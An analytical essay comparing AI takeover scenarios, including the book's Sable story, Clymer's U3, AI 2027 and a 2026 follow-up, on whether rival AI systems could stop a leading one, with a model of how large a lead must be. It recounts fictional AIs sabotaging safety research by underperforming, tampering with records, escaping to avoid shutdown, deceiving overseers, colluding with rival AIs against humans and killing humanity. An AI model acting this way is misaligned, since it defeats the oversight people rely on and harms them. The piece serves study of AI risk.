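Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful for the sake of the argument. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that readers might otherwise have blamed the disaster on a cynical view of AI companies. Galvanic has AI supervisors and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that show whether a model would take a real one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most reckless companies to be much worse, and they think those are the ones that matter, because the world still gets a superintelligence if three responsible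 companies refuse to build one and a fourth goes ahead.

This is a good reason to think that more companies mean more danger, but a weaker reason to expect a single winner. If several companies are reckless, several may build something like Sable at about the same time, unless one succeeds so suddenly that the rest have no chance. In the story, one company succeeds that suddenly because of the three inventions.

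Galvanic is also not careful enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* that this is one of the weakest points in the story. The company could have noticed that Sable was scheming and declined to wire so many GPUs together. They kept the mistake because they expect real companies to make more and stupider mistakes than Galvanic does. A more cautious Galvanic would also have been harder to write about, since the AI that eventually escaped would have had to be cleverer.

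Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return at the moment when Galvanic carries on despite the warning signs. Clymer puts it later, when U3 already controls its own data centre. The earlier point makes the other companies more important, because Galvanic can't save the world just by stopping if one of its competitors may reach the same point a little later. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a company in Galvanic's position to back off and then argue publicly for closing every AI company, including itself.

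They don't ask readers to believe the details. *Why did you pick this setup?* says that they set the story as early as possible because the near future is easier to write about, and that they are unsure when anything like it might happen. They would have liked to offer ten or a hundred stories that all end the same way. They suggest that readers who aren't persuaded try writing a story themselves. In their experience, stories that end well make the AI either too easy to align or too weak.

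It's unclear where a story in which another AI stops Sable would fit. If that AI does what people want, one possible objection is that its makers aligned it too easily. If it doesn't, people may be no safer after Sable loses. Neither objection shows that Sable would win, because both are about what happens to humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in the story's coda. They say that the techniques used to build Sable, its strategies and Galvanic's precautions are only illustrations. They predict only the ending, that humanity doesn't stand a chance against superintelligent AI if development continues in a competitive arms race. On page 157, they compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Nobody can predict its moves, but "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call."

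The comparison works well for a person playing against a machine, but it helps much less with two machines of similar strength, where the result is hard to predict. The coda therefore predicts that people will lose to superintelligent AI in a race between developers, but leaves open whether one developer's system would defeat the others.

### The retelling without the inventions

AI in Context made its version of Sable more like a current language model than the book's version. It reasons in tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and runs as many separate copies rather than one large mind. It changes itself by training its own weights directly, rather than by steering Galvanic's training while working on a mathematics problem. It also lacks the humanlike long-term memory of the book's Sable. AI in Context made some of these changes to keep the video short, but it also wanted to show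 that a dangerous situation might not require a major breakthrough, only more capable versions of existing technology. It says the changes are not a criticism of the book's realism.

A Sable made of separate copies might well escape and stay hidden. The copies would have to coordinate by sending messages, but Rodriguez (2026) describes a real incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to be sealed off from the others, found a way to communicate and organise.

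The other companies are a bigger problem for the video's version of the story than for the book's. In the book, 200,000 GPUs make Sable cleverer than anything else in the world. In the video, the same GPUs would let it run many copies of itself, but a competitor with a similar model and as many chips could run just as many. Several companies are also likely to build scaled-up versions of current models at roughly the same time, since none of them needs to discover a secret method first.

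The video doesn't seem to make clear what Sable does about this. One viewer, commenting on 80,000 Hours' announcement, praised the production but thought the video hadn't explained well how Sable stopped its competitors, since it "just introduced the virus". None of the eight key changes that AI in Context lists is about other companies, but one affects the competition indirectly, because the video drops or simplifies Sable's use of other versions of itself. In the book, one of those versions, Sable-mini, ends up running on every GPU in the world.

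80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the sources behind the video. Under the heading about the AI race, it gives a news report on a call to pause AI research, a page on estimates of the chance of doom, and a survey of AI researchers. These show how worried people are but don't address how far apart the companies are. Under the heading about how realistic the story is, it gives the test results of OpenAI's o1 model as an example of a single run that yielded huge progress. So the video's makers did look for evidence of a sudden leap, even without the inventions. But o1 learned to reason by reinforcement learning, a method that researchers around the world already know about in Clymer's story, and being first with such a method doesn't ensure that a company can keep it to itself for long.

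The book's timetable would not work if Galvanic were only four months ahead, like the company that builds U3. Sable makes its competitors its main concern about five months after it takes over Sable-mini, so another American company could have a system of Sable's ability before the sabotage began. Sable would have to start the sabotage almost at once, with its 2,000 GPUs and little time to gather money or helpers.

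Sable's targets would also be better prepared. A critical comment on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, argues that if AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, superhuman AI will arrive in a world crucially different from today's. Applied to Sable, this means the companies it wanted to sabotage would have capable AI systems to check their training runs and guard their networks. Those systems might be badly behaved as well, or too weak to catch Sable, but the video's version needs a reason for them to fail. In the book, Sable is so far ahead that the question hardly comes up.

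In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways a story like theirs could begin. Two still rely on a breakthrough, one in memory and learning and the other after a decade of stalled progress. The third has no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy and works on its own for longer and longer, while people patch each problem as it appears. Then, on an ordinary day, the world crosses a threshold beyond which "coordinated AIs" could cut humanity out if they tried. Although Yudkowsky and Soares don't present it as an answer to the problem of rival systems, this version doesn't have to keep other companies' systems out of the story, because they can be among the AIs that take over.

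## Two stories in which a second system stays in play

In Clymer's story, the AI systems that U3 fails to hack play no further part, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, nobody finishes building a system that could resist Sable. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese AI system stays in the race until it is strong enough to bargain with the leading American one. This happens in both endings, the one where everyone dies and the one where people survive.

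Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each event in the scenario was his team's best guess at what would follow from the events before it. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the fatal ending first because they found it the most plausible. They then wrote the more hopeful ending as their best guess at how people might keep control from the same starting point. Most of the plot takes place in 2027 and later, so it cannot yet be checked against real events.

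### OpenBrain and its competitors

The leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain trains a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 several other American companies match or beat OpenBrain's public model, so OpenBrain releases a better one. By July 2027 the American competitors' best systems are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January. They see that they're losing and call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side. OpenBrain then releases a cheap version of Agent-3 that is far better than anything they have.

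The main foreign competitor is DeepCent, a Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026. China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, so its government merges the country's best researchers into a group led by DeepCent and builds it a huge, closely guarded data centre beside a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2. Using an insider's access, they copy the model in about 25 pieces from different servers in under two hours. In Clymer's story the stolen copies of U3 secretly work for U3, but Agent-2 is mostly aligned and has no such plan. DeepCent gets a useful research tool and then builds its own systems. The summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* attributes China's near-parity to this theft.

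The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because DeepCent has cut its most important computers off from outside networks. Sable faced the same kind of isolation at military laboratories and got around it by causing a pandemic. Nobody in *AI 2027* finds a comparable way around DeepCent's isolation, and DeepCent stays in the race.

By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI systems now make its research on algorithms 25 times faster than people could alone, so those two months are worth about four years of ordinary progress. DeepCent's systems speed up its own research only tenfold. DeepCent is therefore probably further behind in ability than it was a year earlier, even though it trails by fewer months.

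The White House draws up plans in case America's lead is in danger. It could hand the other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, or bomb Chinese data centres. A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. They mainly worry that it might escape and seek the protection of a foreign adversary. They don't seem to consider that it might reach an understanding with the adversary's AI.

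In September Agent-3, which supervises Agent-4 at OpenBrain, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when its workings are disturbed with random noise, which suggests that it may have been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. The company's leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives then decides by six votes to four, and the story has two endings, one for each way the vote could go.

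### How the American and Chinese systems reach a bargain

In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. By November DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. China's leader fears American power and misaligned AI, and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the two governments miss the chance to make a deal while people could still set its terms.

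The other American companies take no further part in this ending. If they stayed six months behind, they would have something like Agent-3 by early 2028. Agent-3 caught Agent-4, but it was working inside OpenBrain, where it could experiment on copies of Agent-4. A competitor's system would have had to judge Agent-5 from the outside, as Claudius had to judge U3.

In early 2028 DeepCent-2, the new Chinese system, is only mildly superhuman, but it is also misaligned, and it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself given the chance. It could warn the Chinese government, but instead the two systems agree to support each other's interests against people. Their goals differ somewhat, so Kokotajlo and colleagues don't treat them as natural allies. Researchers disagree about whether real AI systems would cooperate like this, but in the story each has something to offer the other.

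Each system then tells its own country's armed forces that the other country is using AI to build terrifying weapons. American commanders, who had been uneasy about taking people out of military decisions, now speed up the use of Agent-5. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans factory construction and the usual regulations don't apply. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. The competition is real to the people involved and gives each AI its best argument for more power, even though the two systems have already reached an agreement.

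In 2029 the two systems propose a way to end the arms race that they helped to start. Both countries will replace their AI with Consensus-1, a new system that the two AIs design together. It is supposed to help America, China and everyone else flourish, but its goals are actually a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs. International monitors watch as the countries replace the chips that run the old systems.

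The two AIs don't need to trust each other for this to work. They have learned how to give a superintelligence whatever goals they choose, so they can build one whose goal is to carry out their agreement. The danger is that one side might cheat during the changeover. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a side that breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own machines that already run the new AI, as well as all of the other side's machines. Either side could hide some data centres that still run the old AI, but once most of its own machines ran the new one, those machines would help to find the hidden data centres.

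DeepCent-2 gains a great deal from the agreement, because it is the weaker system and could lose everything in a war, and the agreement gives its goals a place in the system that takes over the world. Agent-5 gives up the prospect of sole control but avoids a fight. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. It would lose almost nothing by colonising space a few years late, while a risky move might let people, who still have nuclear weapons, stop it for good. The footnote is about Agent-5's patience with people, but the same reasoning would favour a deal with DeepCent-2.

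The story never gives the terms of the deal, so it is unclear how much Agent-5 gives up. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the greatest human experts in every field, and its many copies have lived through the equivalent of a century in six months. If DeepCent-2 is still three months behind at that speed, Agent-5 might be able to defeat it easily and have no reason to share. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they left out the details of the Chinese system's share in the resulting world because it "didn't seem important". The details make no difference to the people in the story, but without them a reader has little basis for judging whether a system so far ahead would compromise at all.

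At first the agreement brings people cures for most diseases, a generous basic income and an end to the threat of war, and most of them conclude that AI alignment has been solved. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 needs the land they live on for its factories and solar panels, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and stores scans of its victims' brains. By this stage the scenario has only one system left, although Collier contrasts it with the single superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

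### The same rival in the slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers, who catch separate copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English so that people can check its thoughts. Safer-1 is much less capable, speeding up research 20-fold compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent begins to catch up.

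To protect OpenBrain's position, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of its five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The competitors' chief executives accept this in return for a place in the combined project. The committee that controls the AI now consists of five to ten technology executives and about as many government officials. OpenBrain has removed its domestic competitors through a legal merger, without the hacking that U3 and Sable use.

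The president can't control DeepCent. By December 2027 it has caught up with OpenBrain, despite having only a fifth as much computing power. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China has to take against them, slow it down by about 25%, and by 40% two months later. Even with superhuman hackers, the US government can therefore only delay DeepCent. China's leaders suspect that their system is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but they think they can't risk slowing down. The safety method they choose seems likely to work and wouldn't take much time, but it fails.

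By April 2028 OpenBrain's researchers have succeeded in building Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence. Some of them want more time to make sure it is aligned, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions and that they don't recommend the course it describes. If Safer-4 had been misaligned, it would probably have made much the same deal as Agent-5 did. The Chinese competitor makes people's position more dangerous in this ending too, and they survive because the safety research happens to work.

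Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats pass this on and offer to prove it if they can examine DeepCent-2's weights, but China's leaders think the offer is a trick. They agree only to have their own older models run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been in charge of security at China's data centres. Safer-4's accusation is correct but has no effect, like the one Claudius made against U3.

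In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it is misaligned and asks what Safer-4 will offer for its help. It has no interest in China and wants resources for its own research projects. The two systems divide resources through something like a game-theoretic calculation. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so they get most of the resources in space and the freedom to act as they like on Earth, while DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more.

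The two AIs use a public peace treaty as cover for a secret one. They again design a Consensus-1, and the same machinery enforces both treaties. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030, protests break out in China, and the government's own AI sabotages attempts to suppress them. The government falls, and most countries join a world federation that the United States plainly controls.

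The two bargains work in nearly the same way, but they turn out very differently for people because Safer-4 represents some humans, whereas nobody represents humans in the race ending. Even so, Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee that controls Safer-4 eventually gives up its power or keeps it indefinitely.

### What the team expected in 2026

*AI 2027* puts one American company well ahead of its domestic rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, describes a closer race, because a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026 and it was reasonable to expect that to continue through 2027. In this scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind, while DeepCent is more than six months behind. The scenario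 also corrects what Kokotajlo now calls a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

This time Agent-4 sees the shutdown coming and lets Chinese hackers steal it. DeepCent's system, also misaligned, joins forces with it. Meanwhile, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge. The US government has Agent-4 and the merged company's system, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment, with full access to each other's memories and records. Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the results are ambiguous, but they are enough for the president to shut Agent-4 down and give most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Claudius was in a similar position but never got such a test.

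Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. Within weeks, it and the Chinese system, now called Deep-2, have some control over weapons in many countries. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and Elara-3 is improving faster than they are, so they offer a deal. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps Earth and gets the last quarter of space on behalf of the United States and its allies.

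In the AI Futures Project scenario, the misaligned systems would probably lose an all-out war, yet they get three-quarters of space. Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it serves, would rather take a smaller share than risk losing everything. Caring about people therefore weakens its bargaining position. Safer-4 did much better in the slowdown ending, where it faced a single misaligned system that had not yet armed itself through other countries.

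Of all these scenarios, this one best supports the hope that a competitor's AI could protect people. Without Elara-3, the United States would have had no strong system to fall back on when it shut down Agent-4. But this worked only because Elara-3 was aligned and the government took its side. The scenario's main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He expects a closer race to produce a wider variety of AI systems, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned and also that at least one is misaligned. He is unsure which effect matters more. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and says the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

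In July 2026 the team recommended a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI slowly and safely, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the team's scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, in which the two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast of how many projects there will be. It suggests that the team sees safety in an agreement that holds every developer back, not in competition itself.

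### A second system on the same weekend

An amateur story on the forum LessWrong sets Sable against another powerful system from the start and still ends with one ruler. It is useful here only for that reason. It is a minor piece with a loose plot and some impossible physics, and it is no guide to what is likely.

Apex, a company that always comes second to Galvanic, hears that Galvanic is about to run Sable on 200,000 GPUs over a weekend. Apex's board panics, skips three months of safety work and runs its own system, Able, on 180,000 GPUs for 48 hours. If Sable's run lasts 16 hours, as in the book, Able gets about 2.7 times as much total computing as Sable.

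Able breaks into Galvanic's network and reads Sable's report. Sable is worried, as in the book, that a more capable successor might not share its goals. Able doesn't have this worry because it has decided that it can grow without building a successor. It feeds Sable false evidence that any successor would fail, which gives it time to build tiny self-copying machines and spread around the world. Sable notices, gives up its own plans and hides inside Able's infrastructure. The two systems are close in computing power, and the author settles the race by making only Sable solve the problem of a successor's goals.

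The story has several alternative endings. In one, Able traps Sable, shuts down every other advanced AI project and forbids people to build anything that could compete with it. Able means well, and people live in comfort without disease or ageing, but it does not let them leave Earth. In another, Able discovers two alien superintelligences expanding across the galaxy and decides it must grow faster to compete with them. It puts all life on Earth into frozen storage and encloses the Sun to collect its energy.

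Able defeats its rival, while Agent-5 makes a deal with DeepCent-2, and in both cases one system ends up in control of Earth. A surviving rival can change which system gains control and what it has to concede. It protects people only if one of the systems wants to protect them, and even Able, in the ending with the aliens, stops putting people first once it has new competitors.

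## How large a lead would have to be

In each of these stories, the leading developer is months ahead of its rivals. OpenMind is four months ahead of its American competitors when U3 turns against it, and OpenBrain is three months ahead of DeepCent around the time it builds Agent-5. Whether such a lead could decide who controls the world depends on how fast AI improves in those months and how long the other steps of a takeover take.

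In a simple model, the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, L months later. The leader's advantage at any moment is its present ability divided by its ability L months earlier, where ability is a measurable quantity such as working speed or the length of task a system can complete. This ratio depends on how the leader's ability grows over time.

### Steady doubling, runaway growth and a ceiling

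If ability doubles every d months, a developer L months ahead has 2^(L/d) times the follower's ability. The absolute difference between them keeps growing, but the ratio stays the same because the follower doubles just as often. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a four-month lead would give the leader about 2.2 times the follower's ability, and a seven-month lead about 3.9 times.

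Growth could also accelerate, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into the time before some date T. The leader's ability at date t is proportional to 1/(T − t), and a lead of L makes it 1 + L/(T − t) times as capable as the follower. The formula must fail before T, because nothing real becomes infinite, but it is a convenient description of an intelligence explosion. A year before T, a four-month lead makes the leader only 1.3 times as capable. The ratio rises to 5 one month before T and to 17 a quarter of a month before T.

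Progress could instead hit a ceiling. The follower would then reach it L months after the leader, however fast progress had been.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Runaway growth, 1 month before T | Runaway growth, ¼ month before T | After a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 5 | level in 1 month |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 5 | 17 | level in 4 months |
| 7 months | 3.9 | 8 | 29 | level in 7 months |

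All of these ratios are far below the 10,000-fold jump in productivity that Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need. If ability doubles steadily every 3.6 months, a developer would need a four-year lead to reach that ratio. For a four-month lead to be enough, ability would have to double every nine days. With runaway growth, a four-month lead produces a 10,000-fold ratio about 18 minutes before T, when the formula is least believable.

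Today's leading companies spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller jump. By the same arithmetic, a developer with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump. A leader two years ahead would have that advantage under steady doubling, while a leader four months ahead would have it for a little over a day under runaway growth. Having allies would reduce the required jump further.

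### How close U3's competitors are when it attacks

U3's progress reaches a ceiling at around 1,000 times the speed of a human expert. It gets there sometime in 2026 and attacks in June or July. Clymer doesn't work out how close the other companies are by then, so any estimate is an inference from his dates and assumes that they stay exactly four months behind.

If U3 reached the ceiling at the beginning of March, the month it took over OpenMind's data centres, its American competitors would reach the ceiling at the beginning of July, as the war starts. For each month later that U3 reached it, they would be one month further from it when the war started. The Chinese company would always reach it three months after the American competitors.

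A competitor one month short of the ceiling could still be far behind. U3 goes from 20 times expert speed to 100 times in a few weeks. If that means four weeks, and U3 kept speeding up at the same rate until it reached the ceiling, a competitor would be working at about 170 times expert speed one month short of the ceiling and about 30 times two months short.

When U3 attacks, the American competitors are probably a short time away from the ceiling, but they could easily still be six or even thirty times slower than U3. They would have caught up by the autumn if nobody had interfered with them.

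### Why a follower doesn't simply repeat the leader's progress

In the model, the follower progresses as fast as the leader. Real followers may be slower, partly for lack of computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A Chinese company might know what to do next and still have to wait for the chips. This matters less between American companies, which can buy chips on the same market.

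Followers also copy the leader. A post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divides the ability of Chinese models into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation, the method Galvanic used to make Sable-mini. The second part depends on American companies staying ahead, since there must be something to copy. So tilmanr and Schaeffer think how far behind China is now matters less than how far behind it would be if American companies slowed down.

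*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, includes a model that can be used to answer questions such as how large a lead would have to be. In the model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, which closes a share of the gap between them. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, so a follower that relies little on it erases a lead faster.

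A made-up example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the leader gains one unit of ability a month and two followers are each four units behind. Each month, the first follower gains 0.9 units from its own research and closes 2.5% of the gap by copying. The second gains 0.3 units from its own research and closes 17.5% of the gap by copying. Both gain one unit a month in total, so both stay four months behind and their results look the same. If the leader stops, the first catches up in 4.2 months and the second in 6.9.

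OpenMind faced this choice when it considered how long it would take to remove U3's malware. Clymer assumes that a six-month stop would put OpenMind two months behind its American competitors. If those competitors were like the second follower, it would still be slightly ahead when it resumed work. He is probably right about the American companies, which do a lot of their own research. But a government wanting to justify a pause would first need to know which kind of competitor it had.

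Theft of a model's weights can erase a lead at once. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are thought to be at level 2 or 3, and they could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. If well-funded spies can steal the weights, a competitor can catch up whenever it likes, as long as it has the skill to use and improve the model. In the U3 story, theft doesn't help competitors because the stolen copies are part of the same conspiracy.

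Finally, the lead that outsiders can measure may not be the real one, because companies keep some models private and hide how they make their models. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that part of its lead consists of knowledge competitors could use.

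### The gaps in late 2026

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the leader is at 27 hours, a follower four months behind is at about 12 or 13 hours, and one seven months behind is at 7 hours. These differences are large for anyone choosing which model to buy, but a follower can do much of the leader's work if someone divides it into smaller pieces.

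The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, so a four-month lead would still multiply the time horizon by about 2.0 to 2.4. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That matters less here, because an error that affects both models equally leaves the ratio of their horizons unchanged. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

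Ratios of task length are hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, equal ratios are closer to equal steps in difficulty, so the problem is smaller for today's models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such scales because AI ability has no unit that, like a degree Celsius, always represents the same increase. Being able to do tasks 2.2 times as long doesn't make the leader 2.2 times as capable, let alone 2.2 times as powerful.

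Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows how quickly a lead can disappear. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead equaled about four months of progress, the same as OpenMind's lead in Clymer's story. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

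A model like GPT-6.2 Astra takes longer than eight days to train, so OpenAI must have been close to finishing it when Anthropic set the record. OpenAI was never four months behind in any sense that would have mattered in a race. The jump in score was real, but the two companies made it at almost the same time. This fits the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, where the nearest competitors trail by one month, much better than the stories in which one American company is months ahead of the others.

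The gap to the best Chinese models is larger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers models whose weights anyone can download, which include the leading Chinese ones. For each, it finds the first date on which a public model with secret weights reached the same score, and counts the days since. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. That includes the 29 days since its weights came out on November 4, when it was 64 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag is partly due to the models being open-weight, not only to their being Chinese.

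Other estimates are longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure from Mozilla, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's estimate for hacking and related skills. Epoch's estimate is close to the seven months that Clymer gives his Chinese company. It also matters more for a takeover story, since U3 and Sable deal with most of their opponents by breaking into data centres. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer or shorter depending on who is holding more back.

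### Whether faster progress widens the gap

These measurements predate AI doing most AI research, and many writers expect a lead to matter more once it does. The blog Planned Obsolescence accepts that the top American companies have been within a few months of one another for about two years, but argues that the same gap in time will become a much larger gap in ability when AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have a system far more powerful than any other. Other companies' systems would then be useless as a defence, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

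*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the same point about a competitor a few months behind and concludes that a single winner becomes more likely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger view, the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does the research, any lead grows faster and faster, so even a small one becomes insurmountable.

The stronger view is right only about runaway growth. With steady doubling, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, even if AI does all the research. If growth has a ceiling, the follower eventually catches up. A small lead becomes insurmountable only if each doubling comes sooner than the last and this continues until the leader has done something irreversible.

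Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and says that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

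Doubling the pace of progress squares the leader's advantage if the lag stays the same. A four-month lead that gave a 2.2-fold advantage would then give a 4.7-fold one. But the lag may not stay the same. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was 130 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. If progress at the frontier is now twice as fast, 64 days bring about as much progress as 128 did before, so on this rough comparison the Chinese follower is almost exactly as far behind in progress as it was. Two models don't prove much, and Raschka's other cases vary a good deal, but these two show that a follower can speed up too.

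Six years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could win even if AI progressed smoothly and many projects took part. He thought that in the past, a country about thirty years ahead of the others would have had enough of an advantage. If AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (less than four months) could be enough. The argument fails if ideas also leak ten or more times faster, because the follower then gets thirty years' worth of discoveries just as quickly. Kokotajlo later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had been "importantly flawed", and he offered an improved version.

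The important quantity in the model is L divided by d, the number of doublings by which the follower is behind. AI shortens d by speeding up research, and it could also shorten L if it helps spies steal methods or helps engineers reverse-engineer a competitor's product. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop includes both each developer's own feedback from AI into research and the improvements that pass between developers. Closed laboratories have strong internal feedback and weak exchange, the combination most likely to put one company far ahead. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, but it suggests that secrecy may affect the outcome as much as speed does.

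A shortage of chips could prevent a runaway feedback loop in AI research, because AI researchers, however numerous, need computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. In its main model, the two substitute for each other easily, so adding AI researchers would keep speeding up progress. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they don't, and the supply of chips limits progress. A lead in software would then be worth much less than a lead in hardware. Nobody has yet shown which model describes a company whose researchers are mostly AI.

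### The steps that stay slow

Even if a leader pulled far ahead of the others, it would still have to turn its ability into power. Epoch's figures suggest that physical capacity grows more slowly than ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. During a four-month lead, the rate at which the world adds chips rises by about a third, while the length of task AI can handle more than doubles.

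AI performance outside benchmarks also seems to lag. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on them. AI research needs these skills most, so the finding doesn't rule out a feedback loop, but AI may improve more slowly at persuading officials or running a factory. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

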